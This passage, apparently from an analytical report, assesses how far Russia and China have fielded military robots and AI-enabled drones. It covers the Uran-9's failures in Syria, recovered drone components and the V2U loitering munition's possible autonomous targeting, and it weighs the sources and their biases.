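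Russia probably missed its 30 percent target for ground robots but far exceeded it for flying drones. In September 2025 Belousov said that uncrewed systems carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions in Ukraine (China Daily, 2025). He had reason to exaggerate, but even half that share would exceed 30 percent, and the "combat power" version of the target explicitly included remotely controlled systems.

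### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 was one of the program's showpieces. Operators steer the 12-ton vehicle by radio, and it carries a cannon, a machine gun and antitank missiles. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defense Ministry institute, described its Syrian trials at a St. Petersburg conference in April 2018, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*.

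Operators were supposed to control the robot from several kilometers away, but the American Foreign Policy Council reports that the actual range was only 300 to 500 meters. Business Insider reported that operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. According to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, Anisimov concluded that Russia's combat ground robots could not yet perform their assigned tasks in ordinary types of combat. Most of these accounts rely on Defence Blog's, so they amount to one source, but it is a strong one because Anisimov was criticizing his own ministry's equipment.

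Official claims continued anyway:

| Date | Event | Stage it proves |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Anisimov describes the failures in Syria | Prototype trials |
| May 2018 | The military announces the combat tests and parades the robot | Prototype trials |
| January 2019 | The head of the arms maker Kalashnikov says the army has adopted it | None beyond trials without confirmation |
| October 2021 | The ground forces' commander says they will accept it in 2022 and use large trials to decide how many to buy | Still not accepted |

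Task & Purpose reported the manufacturer's 2019 claim, and Janes (2021) reported the commander's plan. An analyst who believed the manufacturer would have counted the Uran-9 as fielded nearly three years before the army expected to accept it. United24 Media's *From Hype to Humiliation* later reported that one broke down before reaching combat. The outlet is Ukrainian and had reason to publicize the breakdown, which involved only one vehicle.

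Russia kept working on ground robots after the failure. The Insider reports that experience from Syria helped engineers develop later models such as the Kuryer, which operators can control from 3 to 10 kilometers away. At least 50 Kuryers were in the combat zone by late 2024. Communication remains a weakness, according to internal Russian military documents obtained by Ukrainska Pravda (*Russia's army of robots*, 2026). Leaked documents are among the best evidence about units, but an outlet in a country at war may publish only those that embarrass the enemy.

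### What wreckage can settle

Combat evidence is most reliable for establishing whether units had a system at all, because a state can't easily fake wreckage that its enemy collects. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) compares Russian claims with such evidence, using official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

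In 2021, the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt presented a plan for the Grom, an uncrewed combat aircraft that would direct a swarm of up to ten small drones. Two years later it brought in another company to develop swarm software, and in 2024 it displayed only a revised airframe. Bondar found no evidence that Russia had fielded the swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers she consulted could not confirm its use. The lack of confirmation is some evidence that the swarm has not been fielded, because Russia often tries unfinished weapons in combat. Kronshtadt also advertised AI assistance for operators of its Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced computers that onboard AI usually needs.

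Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant components recovered from Russian uncrewed systems, and American companies had supplied 57 percent of the processors. A missing radio can tell us more than a powerful chip about whether a drone is steering itself. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a cheap Molniya attack drone that carried a camera and a computer but had no visible control antenna. Probably nobody was steering it when it struck, though it may have used the camera to reach a target that a person had chosen before launch.

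### Do Western estimates run high or low?

Jones and colleagues think analyses of the PLA "overwhelmingly focus on improvements and strengths", and they warn that new equipment doesn't automatically make a force effective. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, wants analysts to "right-size the threat". He points to China's dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of skilled staff, and a centralized command that may make poor use of AI advice.

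Other analysts worry about underestimating the two countries. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* argues that the US military has kept secret too much of what it knows about Chinese military AI. It compares this to the years Washington lost while China built islands in the South China Sea. If so, public estimates may lag even when secret ones are accurate. On Russia, Allik and colleagues warned in 2021 against dismissing its robots as a "Potemkin village", or false front. Bondar argues that early judgments of Russia as rigid and technologically weak no longer fit the evidence. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* warns NATO to expect large numbers of Russian uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air.

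These analysts are partly answering different questions. A force can have thousands of drones and still coordinate them badly, so Jones and colleagues could be right about the PLA's effectiveness even if CSBA is right about its technology. Both camps also have a bias, because Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and Estonia, which borders Russia, wants its allies to prepare.

In estimating what Russia has fielded, the greater danger is that the estimate is out of date. Chatham House notes that the 2020 war over Nagorny Karabakh exposed Russia's lack of armed drones and loitering munitions in active service, yet within five years its forces were using both heavily. For China, analysts are more likely to credit units with systems when the evidence shows only orders or trials. Secret programs could still make a cautious estimate too low, so an estimate for China needs a wider range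 than one for Russia.

### The V2U, stage by stage

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone that may choose its own targets. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine's military intelligence service and Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who works closely with the Ukrainian military. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) compiles their findings.

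| Stage | Public evidence | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | No known target; cadets displayed apparent V2Us in Kazan in September 2024 | The drone, or a model of it, existed |
| Budget and contract | None; the developer is unknown | Nothing |
| Trials | No published results, but recovered drones differ in design | Engineers kept revising it |
| Delivery | Russia was using up to 30 to 50 a day by mid-May 2025 | A substantial supply |
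| Fielding | First known combat use in February 2025, then use on several parts of the front | Units could launch it |
| Proven use | Strikes by groups of drones, and parts suited to autonomy | Combat use, but not who chose the targets |

If Russia uses 30 to 50 V2Us a day, it uses 900 to 1,500 a month. No contract is public, but each drone flies only once, so sustaining that rate would require about as many deliveries each month.

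The drone's autonomy is harder to establish. It carries an Nvidia computer that can run AI, a camera, and a drive that could store terrain images for navigating under jamming. Ukrainian intelligence concluded that the drone can search for and select targets by itself, but also found a router and a Ukrainian SIM card that would let an operator steer it over the mobile phone network. Bondar cites Ukrainian analysis that found none of the communication parts an operator would need. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the hardware could find targets only if its developers had trained the software well.

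Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2U drones circled above a village in the Kharkiv region, apparently recognizing each other by the colors on their wings, before diving at vehicles near a parcel depot and people near a market. Either the drones or remote operators may have chosen these targets. If the drones did, their software either could not tell civilians from soldiers or treated all vehicles as military.

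Nearly all this evidence comes from Ukraine, which benefits when reports of Western chips in Russian weapons lead to tighter sanctions. That is a reason for caution about the V2U's autonomy, but it matters little for whether Russia has fielded the drone, since the recovered drones are physical evidence. Working software from a V2U with no radio would be much stronger proof of autonomy. It is about 98 percent likely that Russia has fielded the V2U, and about 75 percent likely that at least some have selected their own targets in combat.
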